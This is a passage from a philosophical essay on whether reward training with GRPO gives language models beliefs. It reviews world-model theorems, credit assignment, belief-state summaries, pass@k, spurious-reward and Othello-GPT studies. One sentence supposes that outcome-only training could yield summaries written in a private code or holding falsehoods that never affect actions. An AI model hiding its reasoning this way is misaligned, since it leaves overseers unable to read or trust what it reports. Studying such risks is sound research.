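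GRPO does not predict what each step will lead to, but this does not rule out agency. Butlin accepts that a system can be an agent if it learns by Monte Carlo control, a similarly simple method. This method records how much reward followed each action over many episodes, then favours the actions with the best records. For Butlin, agency also depends on a system's history. A trained model remains an agent after training ends, but a second model that learned to copy its behaviour from examples is not, even if the two behave identically.

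An agent in this sense may still have only one goal. The system DQN learned to play Atari video games with the game score as its reward. Its developers trained it separately on each game, and it lost the ability to play one game when they trained it on another. Such a system chooses actions for their results, but its states do not have to serve varying goals. Butlin (2023) argues in *Reinforcement learning and artificial agency* that systems that search ahead using a model of their environment are capable of a richer kind of agency, which we may reasonably describe as acting for reasons.

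### What success with many goals requires

Richens and colleagues prove that an agent that succeeds with enough different goals must have learned a model of its environment. Their agents receive a goal and the history of events, then choose an action. A goal can be a sequence of subgoals, such as reaching one place and then another, or a choice between several such sequences. A goal's depth is the number of subgoals in its longest sequence.

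The theorem concerns agents whose chance of achieving any goal up to depth n is at least 1 − δ times the best possible chance. By watching what such an agent does with different goals, one can estimate the probability P that a given action in a given state leads to a given next state. The error of the estimate is at most:

√(2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)))

If P is 0.5 and δ is 0.2, the error is at most about 0.11 for goals up to depth 51 and about 0.06 for goals up to depth 201. The estimate improves as the agent handles longer goals or fails less often.

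The proof uses goals that force the agent to choose between two ranges of outcomes. Suppose a sticky cupboard door opens on 70% of attempts, and the agent must try it ten times. With its first action, the agent commits to either at most six openings or more than six, and it succeeds if the number of openings falls in the range it chose. The best choice is more than six, which has a 65% chance of success. If the limit is seven instead, the best choice is at most seven, which has a 62% chance. The agent's choice therefore changes when the limit reaches seven out of ten, which reveals the door's probability of opening even though the agent never states it.

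The theorem assumes that the environment has finitely many states, that the agent can get from any state to any other, and that the probabilities never change. It also assumes that the agent has at least two actions, sees the whole state, and always makes the same choice in the same circumstances. Language-model agents violate several of these assumptions. They choose tokens partly at random, the household agent sees only part of the house, and an agent that buys the wrong product in the simulated shop cannot go back.

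*General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) extends the theorem to agents that act at random or see only part of their environment. For agents that act at random, δ must be below one half, because an agent that tossed a coin between the two choices about the door would do at least half as well as the best agent without having learned anything about the door. Randomness also makes the estimate less precise. With the same P and δ as before and goals up to depth 101, the error is at most about 0.13, compared with 0.08 for an agent that does not act at random.

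Richens and colleagues also tested agents in random environments with 20 states and five actions. These agents failed completely at some goals, so the theorem's guarantee did not apply to them. The estimates still had a low average error, which shrank as the agents learned to achieve deeper goals.

The number of stages in a goal matters as well as the variety of goals. Richens and colleagues prove that one can learn nothing about these probabilities from an agent that is optimal only for goals it must achieve immediately after its first action. Rewards for multi-stage tasks therefore put more pressure on a model to learn how its environment works than rewards for single-step tasks do.

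However, the theorem does not establish premise 4. It shows that the agent's policy, the whole pattern of its choices, contains enough information to reconstruct the environment. As Richens and colleagues acknowledge, this does not show that the agent uses a model to plan, or what the agent knows. Because the theorem assumes that the agent succeeds, it also recovers the actual probabilities, but it must be possible for a belief to be false. They describe a variant that recovers the agent's own, possibly mistaken model, but it assumes that the agent has such a model and acts consistently with it. To find a belief, we still need to identify the state that guides the action.

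### Many beliefs behind one success

The refund program passes only if the model also gets the dates, the currency and the programming language's division rules right. One action thus depends on many states, which is a general problem for success semantics. The philosopher Simon Blackburn, whom Nanay quotes, warned that an agent's head may contain "an indefinite amount of rubbish" that could misdirect her even when a particular belief is true.

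The standard reply treats the problem like a set of simultaneous equations. One action depends on beliefs 1, 2 and 3, another on beliefs 1, 4 and 5, and a third on beliefs 1, 6 and 7. We can find the content of belief 1 from what it contributes to the success of all these actions. For the model, writing a refund report, crashing somebody else's program and advising a new shop would each depend on the state about the list, together with different other states.

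Robert Brandom objected that an action based on true beliefs can still fail because of a fact about which the agent has no belief. In Nanay's example, someone correctly believes that there are cookies in the kitchen cupboard but doesn't know that the door is locked. Whyte replied that people who act also believe that nothing will get in their way.

Nanay thinks this answer fails on either of two definitions of the extra belief. If it is a belief people need in order to act, the answer is wrong, because people only need to not believe there is an obstacle. If it is whatever further belief would guarantee success, the theory is true by definition and explains nothing. González de Prado Salas thinks it is too hasty to call the theory empty, because we can still learn something by comparing actions. Someone who believes that the water in a pot is boiling might cook pasta in it or use it to calibrate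 a thermometer. Rotten pasta spoils only the cooking and salt spoils only the calibration, so neither condition belongs to the belief's content. But very low air pressure spoils both, and however many actions we compare, they may still share a condition that has nothing to do with what the person believes.

Dokic and Engel argue that beliefs about obstacles can be implicit. When someone lifts a glass, her success puts her in a position to know that it was not glued to the table, even if she never thought about glue. González de Prado Salas replies that this works only if she succeeds. The theory explains failure by a false belief, but a person who cannot lift a glass has no grounds for concluding that nothing is holding it down.

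Blackburn and Nanay give up the claim that truth guarantees success. Blackburn holds that part of a belief refers to a particular insect if the actions based on that part, when they succeed, typically do so partly because of something about the insect. González de Prado Salas objects that a bird catches an insect partly because of the insect's path and the condition of the air, and that which of these we mention depends on what we want to explain.

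Nanay holds that an agent is more likely to succeed when a simple action-guiding state is correct, whatever else is in the agent's mind. González de Prado Salas replies that too many conditions make success more likely. A frog in the Northern Hemisphere is more likely to catch a fly if the fly is also in the Northern Hemisphere, but the frog does not represent hemispheres. We cannot solve this by choosing the condition that raises the probability most, because "the fly is there and no leaf is in the way" raises it more than "the fly is there".

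On the historical reading, GRPO's comparison of attempts helps with this problem. If the disk is full and all eight refund programs fail, every advantage is zero and the network does not change. The same is true of any obstacle that affects all the attempts equally. But an empty list strengthens whatever produced the guard, because programs with the guard then do better than programs without it.

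González de Prado Salas could answer that every past success still required a working disk, since he raises a similar objection to theories based on evolution. But the state occurs when a list may be empty and not otherwise, while it occurs equally often whether or not the disk is full. If we also require a state to carry information about what it represents, as Coelho Mollo and Millière do, we can rule out the disk. This requirement does not rule out conditions that vary together with the state. If all the customers without refunds in training were also new customers, we couldn't use either the comparison or the requirement to determine which of the two facts the state is about.

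### One reward for thousands of tokens

Computer scientists call their version of the many-beliefs problem credit assignment. A reward for a long attempt does not identify the step that earned it, and GRPO gives every token in an attempt the same advantage. Suppose that four of the eight refund programs begin with a cheerful comment, and that one of these four passes. Each pass has an advantage of about +1.73 and each failure about −0.58, so the comment's total is about zero (1.73 − 3 × 0.58), while the guard's is about +3.46 (2 × 1.73).

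If the comment had opened both successful programs and none of the others, it would have received as much credit as the guard. Such coincidences tend to even out over many groups, but if the comment always accompanies the guard, more training will not separate them. Training can separate two states only if some attempts contain one without the other, just as solving the simultaneous equations requires actions that share one belief and differ in the rest.

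The training program also accounts for how each connection in the network affected the probability of the tokens the model wrote, so a state that didn't influence the text gets no credit. But a state that influenced only the comment can get some credit, even if it didn't contribute to success.

Some other methods assign credit more selectively. In Q-learning, the method behind DQN, the system estimates how much reward each action will eventually bring, then corrects the estimate by comparing it with what happened:

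error = reward + γ × value of the best next action − old estimate

The factor γ makes later rewards count for less. Suppose the household agent valued opening a cupboard at 0.3. Opening it earns no reward, but the agent finds a mug there, and its best next action has a value of 0.8. If γ is 0.9, the error is 0 + 0.72 − 0.3, or +0.42. Training then raises the value of opening the cupboard without crediting the agent's earlier detour to the sink.

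### Weights, activity and written reasoning

The reward directly changes only the network's weights, the lasting strengths of its connections. These weights are the obvious candidates for beliefs that a model keeps between tasks, such as the belief that dividing by zero crashes a program. People similarly keep beliefs while they are asleep or thinking about something else.

The weights, however, are the same for every task, so they cannot on their own be the belief that this particular list may be empty. The candidate for that belief is a pattern of activity that forms as the model reads the task and disappears after the attempt, possibly before the reward arrives. Training strengthens the weights that produced the pattern and let it influence the program, so that similar patterns will have the same influence in future tasks.

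A reasoning model may also write "this list may be empty" before it writes any code. The sentence remains available for the rest of the attempt, and it is much easier to interpret than a pattern of activity because it is in English. But it guides the program only if the model's later activity depends on it. The first chess model of Kim and colleagues, for example, often did not use its own written ratings. An experimenter can test for this dependence by changing the sentence to "this list is never empty" and letting the model continue. If the model still writes the guard, the information probably reached the program in another way, such as by the model rereading the task.

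### Grading a belief and rewarding its results

A designer can also make the written text matter by removing the other ways a model could carry information from one step to the next. *ABBEL* (Lidayan, Bjorner and colleagues, 2025) does this for tasks with many steps. In the word game Wordle, a player has six guesses to find a secret word and learns after each guess which letters are correct. Ordinarily, a model would see all its earlier guesses and the feedback on them. With ABBEL, it writes a short summary of what it knows, called a belief state, and updates it with each new guess and its feedback. It chooses the next guess from the instructions and this summary alone, so anything it learned in an earlier round can influence the guess only if it is in the summary.

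Lidayan and colleagues first tested the summaries on three models, since surpassed by newer ones, without training them further. They used 40 tasks in each of five environments, including Wordle, a number-code guessing game and a customer service simulation. Compared with access to the full record, the summaries lowered success by up to 17% for Gemini 2.5 Pro, 50% for DeepSeek V3 and 58% for DeepSeek R1.

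The researchers could often trace the drop to something false or missing in a summary. In one case, a model wrongly concluded that the code could not contain the same digit twice. In others, models recorded events that had never happened. The errors passed from one summary to the next. Models corrected an error if new feedback contradicted it, but sometimes they had already wasted too many turns to recover. We would expect a false belief to affect an agent's actions in this way. But the design of the system gave the summaries this role, so the result does not show that a reward did.

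The models may also use such summaries even when they don't have to. With the full record available, they often began their reasoning by summarizing the information so far. When DeepSeek R1 had a summary instead of the full record, it used on average 62% fewer tokens to choose an action.

Lidayan and colleagues then trained models with GRPO. They suspected that a single reward at the end of a task gives too little guidance about what a summary should contain, so they added a reward for the summaries. The model writes several summaries from the same starting point, a grader scores each one, and the training program compares the scores within the group. One grader measures how well past information can be reconstructed from the summary. In a collaborative coding environment, training with this grader reduced the gap to models with the full record from 21% to 8% and halved the training data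 needed. In a game of numerical deduction, a grader designed for the game eliminated the gap.

A grader rewards a summary for its content, whereas an outcome reward depends on what the model achieves by acting on the summary. Only the outcome reward fits premise 1 directly, because success then helps determine what a state is about. Grading summaries against the facts takes for granted what their words mean. A model trained only this way might write accurate summaries but not use them. Training only on outcomes might produce summaries that are in a private code or include falsehoods that never affect the model's actions.

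A grader's standard can also fall short of truth. A summary that repeats all the feedback in Wordle is enough to reconstruct the past perfectly, even if the model has concluded nothing about the secret word. Tang and colleagues used a stricter check for their household and shopping agents, comparing each agent's written understanding of its situation with what the agent observed next. That observation depends on the environment, so the check can expose a mistake that a record of the past would not. But their method also rewarded success at the task, so we can't tell from its advantage over ordinary GRPO which of the two rewards gave the written statements their role.

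Outcome rewards can become more selective if long summaries are penalised. Ordinarily, a useless entry doesn't lower the reward, so its survival is no evidence that it helped. With a penalty, an entry that doesn't help the model's later actions lowers the reward, so training favours removing it and keeping the entries that do help. Lidayan and colleagues therefore also tried penalising the longest summaries. On tasks that required answers to several questions, the resulting model used 67% as much memory as MEM1, an earlier system that keeps its whole reasoning as its memory, and performed 40% better.

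## How much the reward stage changes a pretrained model

Premise 5 is that the reward stage, not pretraining, gave the model's states their role in guiding successful action. The refund example gives a reason to doubt this. Two of the model's eight programs contained the guard before the reward stage had made any adjustments, so the pretrained network could already produce it. The reward stage may have built a new connection between an internal state and the guard, or it may only have made the model rely more often on a connection formed during pretraining.

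Researchers have mostly studied whether the reward stage enables a model to solve problems it could not solve before. This question concerns abilities rather than beliefs, but the answer bears on premise 5. If a base model solves a problem by sound steps in one attempt out of twenty, it presumably already has the internal states that the solution needs, and some of the connections through which those states guide its output.

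### One attempt or a hundred

The usual measure is pass@k, the share of problems for which at least one of k attempts is correct. If a model has a probability p of solving a problem on each attempt, and the attempts are independent, its chance of solving the problem at least once in k attempts is:

1 − (1 − p)^k

Pass@k is the average of these chances over all the problems in a test.

Suppose a test has 100 problems. The base model has a 5% chance per attempt of solving each of 80 problems and cannot solve the other 20. Its pass@1 is 80 × 0.05 / 100, or 4%. With 100 attempts at each problem, it has a 99.4% chance of solving each of the 80, so its pass@100 is about 79.5%. After the reward stage, the model can solve only 60 problems, but it has a 90% chance per attempt of solving each one. Its pass@1 is 54% and its pass@100 is about 60%.

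After the reward stage, the model's score rises from 4% to 54% with one attempt per question, but falls from 79.5% to 60% with 100 attempts. The base model overtakes the trained model at 28 attempts. A single-attempt score mostly reflects how reliably a model solves the problems it can solve, while a score over many attempts mostly reflects how many problems it can solve at all.

Failure in all k attempts does not show that a model cannot solve a problem, even when k is large. A model with a 0.1% chance per attempt still has only a 23% chance of solving the problem in 256 attempts, so it will usually look incapable. But a program that typed at random would eventually produce every correct solution, so k has to be a practical number of attempts.

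### More reliable, but on fewer problems

Yue and colleagues found that the two curves cross in this way in mathematics, programming and problems about pictures. For mathematics, they took five base models with 7 to 32 billion parameters, four from the Qwen2.5 family and one from the Llama family, and compared them with versions that had gone through the reward stage. The tests ranged from school exercises to competition problems. The trained models did better on a single attempt, but the base models overtook them after tens or hundreds of attempts. On the Minerva benchmark, the largest base model solved about 9% more of the problems than its trained counterpart when each had 128 attempts.

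They also followed one model through training. Qwen2.5-7B practised on 2,000 competition problems with GRPO, and they tested it on those problems and on 821 others from the same collection:

| Training steps | Practised problems, pass@1 | Practised problems, pass@256 | Other problems, pass@1 | Other problems, pass@256 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 9.9% | 67.2% | 10.2% | 69.1% |
| 150 | 26.1% | 66.3% | 25.1% | 68.3% |
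| 300 | 33.6% | 65.3% | 27.1% | 66.6% |
| 450 | 42.5% | 64.3% | 28.3% | 63.9% |

In the first 150 steps, the model improved about equally on the problems it practised and on the others. After that, its pass@1 rose by another 16.4 points on the practised problems but by only 3.2 points on the others, which means much of the later improvement was specific to the practised problems. Meanwhile, its pass@256 slowly fell on both sets.

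The trained models also solved nearly the same problems as their base models. On the 30 problems of the 2024 American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME), a base model solved 23 at least once, and its trained version solved 19 of those 23 and no others. In a sample of programming problems, the base model solved 23 and the trained model solved 20, including one that the base model had not solved.

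Base models also show some of the habits that people associate with the reward stage, such as rechecking their work. One AIME problem is to find how many of a town's 900 residents own all four of certain items. Yue and colleagues picked one solution from a large sample produced by the Qwen base model, which had no reward training. In that solution, the model reached an equation with a negative number of residents, wrote that this could not be right, and tried again. It hit another contradiction, then found the correct answer, 73, on its third approach.

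Yue and colleagues conclude that the reward stage selects among lines of reasoning the base model already had. In their comparison, distillation, which trains a model to imitate solutions written by a stronger one, raised the whole pass@k curve well above the base model's. This is a difficulty for premise 5, because imitating solutions is a form of text prediction, and here it extended the range of problems the model could solve while training on checked outcomes did not.

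### Scoring the reasoning as well as the answer

Wen and colleagues reply that pass@k overstates what base models can do. A model that makes hundreds of attempts at a math problem will sometimes reach the right answer through bad reasoning. They therefore count an attempt as successful only if both the reasoning and the answer are correct. As in their training experiment, a language model judged the reasoning, and they checked a sample of its judgments by hand. By this measure, DAPO-Qwen-32B, a trained model with 32 billion parameters, beat its base model at every number of attempts up to 1,024.

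Yue and colleagues had tested the same trained model on AIME problems, scoring only its final answers, and found that the base model eventually overtook it. The choice of score can therefore change which of the two models comes out ahead. The stricter score is better for assessing premise 5, because a correct answer reached by luck is no evidence that the base model had the states a solution requires.

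But lucky guesses can't explain all of the original findings. Yue and colleagues read the solutions to the hardest school problems that each model had managed to solve. The base model had at least one sound solution for 24 of its 25 problems, and the trained model for 23 of its 25. These are small samples, but people judged them, not another model. The curves also crossed in programming, where guessing is close to useless. (On a later set of programming problems, according to Wen and colleagues, other researchers found a trained model that stayed ahead, so the results for code conflict as well.)

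### New skills from old steps

A second reply accepts that the reward stage works on skills the base model already has, but argues that improving them is enough to produce new ones. Wang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *New Skills or Sharper Primitives?*, consider a problem that takes five steps. If a model gets each step right 30% of the time, and the steps are independent, it solves the problem with probability 0.3^5, or about 0.24%. If training raises each step to 70%, this rises to 0.7^5, or about 17%. The model can now solve a problem that had seemed out of reach, although it may have learned no new steps.

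To test this, Wang and colleagues invented problems that a model was unlikely to have seen in pretraining. In one set, the letters a to g stand for the digits 0 to 6 in base seven, and each expression is a move forwards or backwards along a line. Moving forwards by "ad" (3) and then backwards by "ef" (33) is the same as a backwards move of "ec" (30). Other sets used combinations of rotor settings, knitting instructions and turns of a Rubik's Cube. The models practised only single operations, for 100 training steps, and then attempted problems with two to five operations.

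Of the problems that a model had failed in all 128 attempts before training, 22.6% became solvable afterwards, meaning that at least one attempt in eight succeeded. The average success rate on these problems was about 60%. Success on a whole problem correlated with the product of the success rates for its steps, with correlations between 0.69 and 0.96. Some skills got worse, particularly in the Llama and Gemma models, which lost accuracy on single operations they had previously performed well. This happened because training maximises the average reward, so it can weaken one skill while improving others.

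### Help at the edge of a model's ability

Cai, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, started from the fact that a model learns nothing from GRPO when all its attempts at a problem fail, so it learns least from the hardest problems. They made 256 attempts at each training problem to find the limit of the model's ability. They then chose 20 problems near that limit, had a stronger model write solutions, and trained the weaker model to imitate them. Next, they trained it with ordinary GRPO on problems matched to its current level. They repeated the whole cycle three times.

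Across five models and three mathematical tests, the curriculum raised pass@256 by an average of 9.8 percentage points over the base models, while ordinary training with verifiable rewards lowered it by 0.5 points. Counting each model's failures separately, the base models left 538 problems unsolved after 256 attempts. After the curriculum, the models solved 226 of these but left 350 problems unsolved in total, so they must have failed on 38 that the base models had solved.

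These results are hard to use in support of premise 5 because the model imitated written solutions before the reward reinforced anything, so any new line of reasoning may have come from those solutions. There were only about 60 of them over three cycles, which suggests that the reward contributed much to spreading what they contained, but the main comparison does not separate the effect of the reward from that of the solutions.

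The starting scores are also a reason for caution. One of the five models, DeepSeek-R1-0528-Qwen3-8B, solved none of the 2024 AIME problems on a single attempt and 16.7% of them within 256 attempts, yet Wen and colleagues considered it capable enough to judge the reasoning of others. The test conditions may have lowered its score, in which case part of the improvement could come from adapting to those conditions.

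### Why the studies disagree

Part of the disagreement is over how small a chance of success counts as an ability to solve a problem. A model with a 0.24% chance per attempt has about a 27% chance of at least one success in 128 attempts and about a 92% chance in 1,024. Two researchers can agree on these probabilities and still reach different conclusions. One who stops at 128 attempts will usually classify the problem as out of reach and credit training with a new ability, while one who continues to 1,024 will usually find a correct solution and conclude that the model had the ability before training.

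How much training adds also depends on the problems. Benchmarks of school and competition mathematics resemble material from pretraining, so the base models already solve most of these problems occasionally, which leaves little for training to add at a large k. The algebra that Wang and colleagues invented leaves much more room for improvement. They also trained on single steps, which the model gets right often enough to earn rewards, and tested on combinations of steps, where small improvements in each step multiply.

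Even ordinary training with verifiable rewards has varying effects. In experiments by Cai and colleagues, it raised the pass@256 of Qwen3-8B on the 2024 AIME problems from 23.3% to 36.7%, a gain of only four problems out of 30. It lowered the pass@256 of a Llama model on MATH-500 from 73.6% to 55.4%, a loss of about 90 competition problems out of 500. Any claim about whether the reward stage creates abilities is therefore incomplete without the model, the problems and the number of attempts.

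On any of these accounts, pretraining supplied a good deal of what the trained model uses. If premise 5 means that the relevant states did nothing useful before the reward stage, it is false for most of the problems in these studies. The reward may still have changed why the states are there and what they are for, but pass@k doesn't measure that.

### Rewards that have nothing to do with the truth

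Experiments with random or incorrect rewards challenge the premise more directly. In *Spurious Rewards*, Shao, Li and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a model specialised in mathematics, with random rewards. Its accuracy on MATH-500 rose by 21.4 percentage points, compared with 29.1 points when they rewarded correct answers and 24.1 points when they rewarded wrong ones.

With the same treatment, models from the Llama 3 and OLMo 2 families often improved little or got worse. According to Gupta and Joshi, the Qwen model's gains also largely vanished on the 2025 AIME problems, which are newer than the model.

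Shao and colleagues attribute the effect to the safeguard in GRPO that limits how far one adjustment can change the model. In a typical setting, the program stops reinforcing a token once it has become 20% more probable than when the model wrote it. A token with a probability of 1% reaches this limit at 1.2%, but one with a probability of 90% can never reach it, because 20% more would be 108%. Random rewards push each token up about as often as down, and without the limit these pushes would tend to cancel out. With the limit, they favour whatever the model already does most. Qwen2.5-Math often writes program code as part of its reasoning, without running it, and this apparently helps it. After training with useless rewards, the share of its answers containing such code rose from 65% to more than 90%.

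*Exploration vs Exploitation* (2025) disputes this explanation. It finds the effect of the limit too small to account for the gains and attributes them to the strength of the model, because a random reward reinforces fewer wrong answers when the model is usually right. A third explanation is that the model had already seen the test. Gupta and Joshi report that, given the first 60% of each MATH-500 problem, Qwen2.5-Math-7B reproduced the rest for 54.6% of the problems and Llama 3.1 for 3.8%. *Spurious Rewards Paradox* (2026) hypothesizes that such a model didn't score higher from the start because it was working problems out, and that training with useless rewards switches it to retrieving stored answers.

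The original gains may also be smaller than they look. Chandak, Goel and Prabhu compared the starting scores in several such papers with official or standardised results and found discrepancies. Graphcore, a chip company, gives a gap of about 15 points for the original paper in its summary, *Spurious Rewards*, with a reported starting score of 49.4% against 64.3% elsewhere. If the higher figure is right and the final scores stand, random rewards improved the model by about 6.5 points and accurate rewards by about 14.2, more than twice as much. In *Spurious Rewards and Spurious Prompts*, a follow-up by the original researchers, an irrelevant prompt improved the same model's score by 19.4% over the default prompt, so at least some of the improvement was available without training.

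### A coin toss as a control

Contamination cannot explain every case. In *Probe with Participation Trophies*, Mao, Yu and colleagues (2026) used newly generated arithmetic problems and one model, the seven-billion-parameter OLMo-2. They trained copies saved at different points in pretraining, each with accurate rewards and, separately, with random ones. They also took copies from mid-training, when the model still learns to predict text, but from a smaller selection with more high-quality and task-related material.

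Early in pretraining, neither kind of reward helped. The copy from the end of pretraining initially answered 2.5% of the problems correctly. Accurate rewards raised its score by an average of 79.5 points, and random rewards by 4.3. After five billion tokens of mid-training, the model started at 13.5%, and random rewards raised its score by an average of 26.8 points. Four of the eight runs accounted for this gain, ending between 59.0% and 77.5%. The effect of random rewards varied widely among the twelve copies from mid-training, from an average loss of 11.8 points to that gain of 26.8, and the average change exceeded 10 points for only three.

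Mao and colleagues then trained two copies of the model, one from the end of pretraining and one from the start of mid-training, on the same answers with the same random rewards. The later copy rose from 13.5% to 80.0% in its best run, which used answers written by the earlier copy. The earlier copy never got above 9.5% with those answers. Since the answers and rewards were the same, the difference must lie in what each network was already disposed to learn.

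In another experiment, random tokens replaced the questions, so there was no problem to solve. When the prompt still included the instruction to solve a mathematical problem and show the reasoning, one run's score on real problems rose from 20.5% to 68.5%. Without the instruction, no run scored above 23%. The model apparently needed a cue to produce mathematical behaviour, and the random rewards then happened to strengthen some of it.

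This matters for belief because the success theory depends on why training kept the states. Mao and colleagues prove that when a coin toss determines the reward, replacing the verifier with any other leaves the probability of each possible course of training unchanged. Such training completely fails the test for premise 2, which is whether a different fact would have changed the network differently. If the reward did not depend on truth, training did not select the states for their truth. The model may still give many more right answers afterwards, but whatever connects its states to those answers came from pretraining or from the question, since the reward contained no information about those answers.

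Truth may still matter when rewards are accurate. For the copy from the end of pretraining, nearly all of the improvement depended on rewarding the right answers. For Qwen2.5-Math on MATH-500, random rewards produced between about half and three quarters of the improvement that accurate rewards did, depending on which starting score one accepts. Random rewards can therefore serve as a control, like a placebo in a drug trial. Improvement that also appears with random rewards is poor evidence that checked outcomes gave the states their role, and any improvement beyond that is better evidence.

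### Attention heads that were already there

Park, Jeong and Kang (2025), in *Thinking Sparks!*, looked for the change inside the network. They examined attention heads, components that determine which earlier tokens the network draws on when it processes the current one. Every 100 training steps, they identified the heads that contributed most to a model's answers on competition mathematics and compared them with the heads that had mattered at the start.

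When a small Qwen model learned by imitating worked solutions, many additional attention heads became important. About half of them did so in the first 100 steps, and most remained important to the end. When the same model learned with GRPO, only a few additional heads became important at any time. Their number rose and fell with the reward, some soon stopped being important, and the final set was small. Park and colleagues conclude that GRPO makes limited, targeted changes that mostly put existing knowledge to better use. They connect this with earlier work that found that reinforcement learning makes sparse changes and compared it to a scalpel.

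The heads were in the network before GRPO, so training changed how much they contributed. Park and colleagues took the model from before GRPO and halved the output of the heads that would become important after 100 steps. Its score on the 2024 AIME problems fell from 13.3% to 3.3%, or from four problems to one, while its score on an easier test rose from 56% to 63%. These heads were therefore affecting the model's answers before any reward had strengthened them, and their effect depended on the task.

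This method can't establish what a head is for. In a larger model trained by distillation, switching off the heads that the analysis linked to reasoning raised the AIME score from 40.0% to 53.3%, so either those heads do something else or the analysis picked out the wrong ones.

A model can also have internal states that match facts before it receives any reward. For example, the two models in the city-name experiment that Williams discusses had internal patterns that matched latitude and longitude, though neither had been trained on human feedback. A later reward stage might make such a model better at geography by strengthening the connection between these patterns and its answers, without having to create the patterns.

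### Small changes with large effects

A low-rank adapter changes a network without altering its original weights. The program adds a pair of narrow tables of numbers beside each large table of weights and trains only the additions. A large table with 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns contains about 16.8 million weights, while a pair of added tables with a width of 16 contains about 131,000, or 0.8% as many. Mao and colleagues used such adapters when they gave two copies of their model the same answers and rewards, so even the run that reached 80.0% left the original weights unchanged.

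Small changes in the weights can thus have large effects on behaviour, partly because a model takes many steps to reach an answer and slight shifts at each step compound. If it gets each of 20 steps right 90% of the time, it gets all 20 right in about 12% of attempts. At 98% per step, it does so in about 67%.

The amount of computing in the reward stage doesn't determine how much behaviour changes either. R1-Zero's reward stage raised its accuracy on AIME problems about fivefold, using less than 1% of the computing of pretraining by a rough estimate from DeepSeek's figures. Even if the model's 5.3 million attempts averaged 10,000 tokens each, which is probably generous, they would total 53 billion tokens, or about 0.4% of the 14.8 trillion in pretraining. Each token takes more computing in the reward stage, because the model has to generate it before the training program can process it, but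 even at twice the computing per token, the share would still be below 1%.

R1-Zero dates from January 2025, and its reward stage may not be typical of later ones. At 50 times the scale, the same stage would involve about 2.7 trillion tokens, or 18% as many as pretraining. It would no longer be small in compute, whether or not it changed many weights. Agents that work on long tasks also need more tokens for each attempt, and computing power to run the websites, programs or simulated households they act in.

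The experiments on new abilities were much smaller. Wen and colleagues note that training is so expensive that most studies use models with at most 32 billion parameters. The run that Yue and colleagues followed most closely lasted 450 steps and included about 460,000 attempts, less than a tenth as many as R1-Zero made. Cai and colleagues cite work in which longer, carefully controlled training extended what a model could solve. Yue and colleagues leave open whether more training would change their result, and they suggest that models may need repeated interaction with an environment to go beyond what pretraining gave them. A model that only answers questions learns from text it was already likely to write, whereas an agent also reads the results of its actions, such as an error message from a program that nobody has run before. Those results can lead it to attempt things it would hardly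 ever have tried from the question alone.

A verifier that returns 1 or 0 gives at most one bit of information per attempt, however long the attempt is. R1-Zero's 5.3 million attempts therefore yielded at most about 660 kilobytes of information about which answers were right. That is far too little to supply what a network has learned about chemistry or the history of Poland, but enough to select among a great many dispositions that pretraining has already produced.

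## What the reward stage changes in the attribution of belief

Before the reward stage, the refund model wrote the guard in two attempts out of eight. Suppose it now writes the guard in nine attempts out of ten, and only where a list may be empty. Pretraining supplied most of what the model uses to do this, and the reward stage mostly made it do so more often. Whether the model has gained a belief depends on what one thinks a belief is, and at least four answers are defensible.

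The boldest claim is that the reward stage creates beliefs. The best evidence comes from tasks that a model can barely do after pretraining. In experiments by Mao and colleagues, one such model improved greatly when it was rewarded for right answers but hardly at all when it was rewarded at random. The case is stronger still for agents. If beliefs are states that guide action, a system that doesn't act has no beliefs, however much information it contains. A base model only continues a text, whereas an agent that has learned household tasks opens a cupboard because of what it may then be able to do.

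A more cautious view is that the states already existed before the reward stage, which gave them a new standard of success. Feathers probably kept animals warm long before they helped any of them fly. Similarly, pretraining kept the state that leads the model to write the guard because it helped predict what programmers write, and the reward stage strengthened it because programs with the guard did not crash. This changes what counts as a mistake. If the state fails to occur when a list may be empty, a base model has made a mistake only if the programmer whose text it is predicting wrote a guard there, whereas the trained model has made one because its program will crash on an empty list.

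One could also accept these verdicts only for the subjects the training covered. No refund test depends on which city is Poland's capital, so it is hard to see how passing such tests could turn the model's states about Warsaw into beliefs. Coelho Mollo and Millière limit their argument about human feedback in a similar way, claiming that such feedback gives a model's states functions involving the world at least in domains where it emphasised factual accuracy.

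Finally, one could conclude that the reward stage changes nothing important, for either of two opposite reasons. The base model's states may already have been about the world, and the reward only made the model more reliable. Or the trained model may still be a text predictor, whose predictions are now shifted towards what a verifier accepts.

### What a network learned from lists of Othello moves

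The best case that base models already had content is what Coelho Mollo and Millière call the argument from pre-training. They start from the fact that there are many more ways to describe the world than states of it to describe. Suppose people write about the capitals of 200 countries in 50 wordings. A model could learn the 10,000 sentences separately, or learn 200 country-capital pairs and 50 wordings. The second solution takes up much less of the network, so training tends to favour it. Coelho Mollo and Millière also cite a proof that lowering the prediction loss amounts to compressing the text more efficiently. If a well-structured part of the world produced the text, they argue, the most efficient compression follows that structure. An internal state could then have the function of tracking the world, even though training scores only the prediction of the next token.

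The main example in *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?* (Goldstein and Levinstein, 2026) is Othello-GPT, a network that Li and colleagues described in 2023. Othello is a board game in which two players place discs on 64 squares and turn over each other's discs. The researchers trained the network only on lists of moves, such as F5, D6, C3, without describing the board or the rules, and it learned to produce mostly legal moves. To test whether the network represented the board, they trained probes, which are separate classifiers, to classify each square as black, white or empty from the network's activity. The probes had an error rate of 1.7%, or about one wrong square per board.

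A successful probe does not prove that the network uses the board. The network's activity might only preserve the list of moves, and the probe might have learned to reconstruct the board from that. So the researchers altered the activity to match a different board, and the network's predictions changed to match that board too. Nanda and colleagues later found that the network records each square as "mine", "yours" or "empty", from the perspective of the player to move. Memory of particular games could not explain the results. Othello has four possible opening moves, and the researchers left all the games that started with one of them out of the training data. The network did just as well on those games as on the others.

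Later findings make Othello-GPT look less like a player who understands the game. Lin and colleagues reported in 2024 that it computes its moves from the board using thousands of narrow rules rather than a few general principles. Vafa and colleagues found that networks can do well on the usual tests even when their internal models of a game or a city map are not very coherent. Goldstein and Levinstein suggest that a patchwork of rules may make the network's behaviour less psychological. But the rules Lin and colleagues describe still take the board as input, so their finding does little to weaken the claim that the network represents the board.

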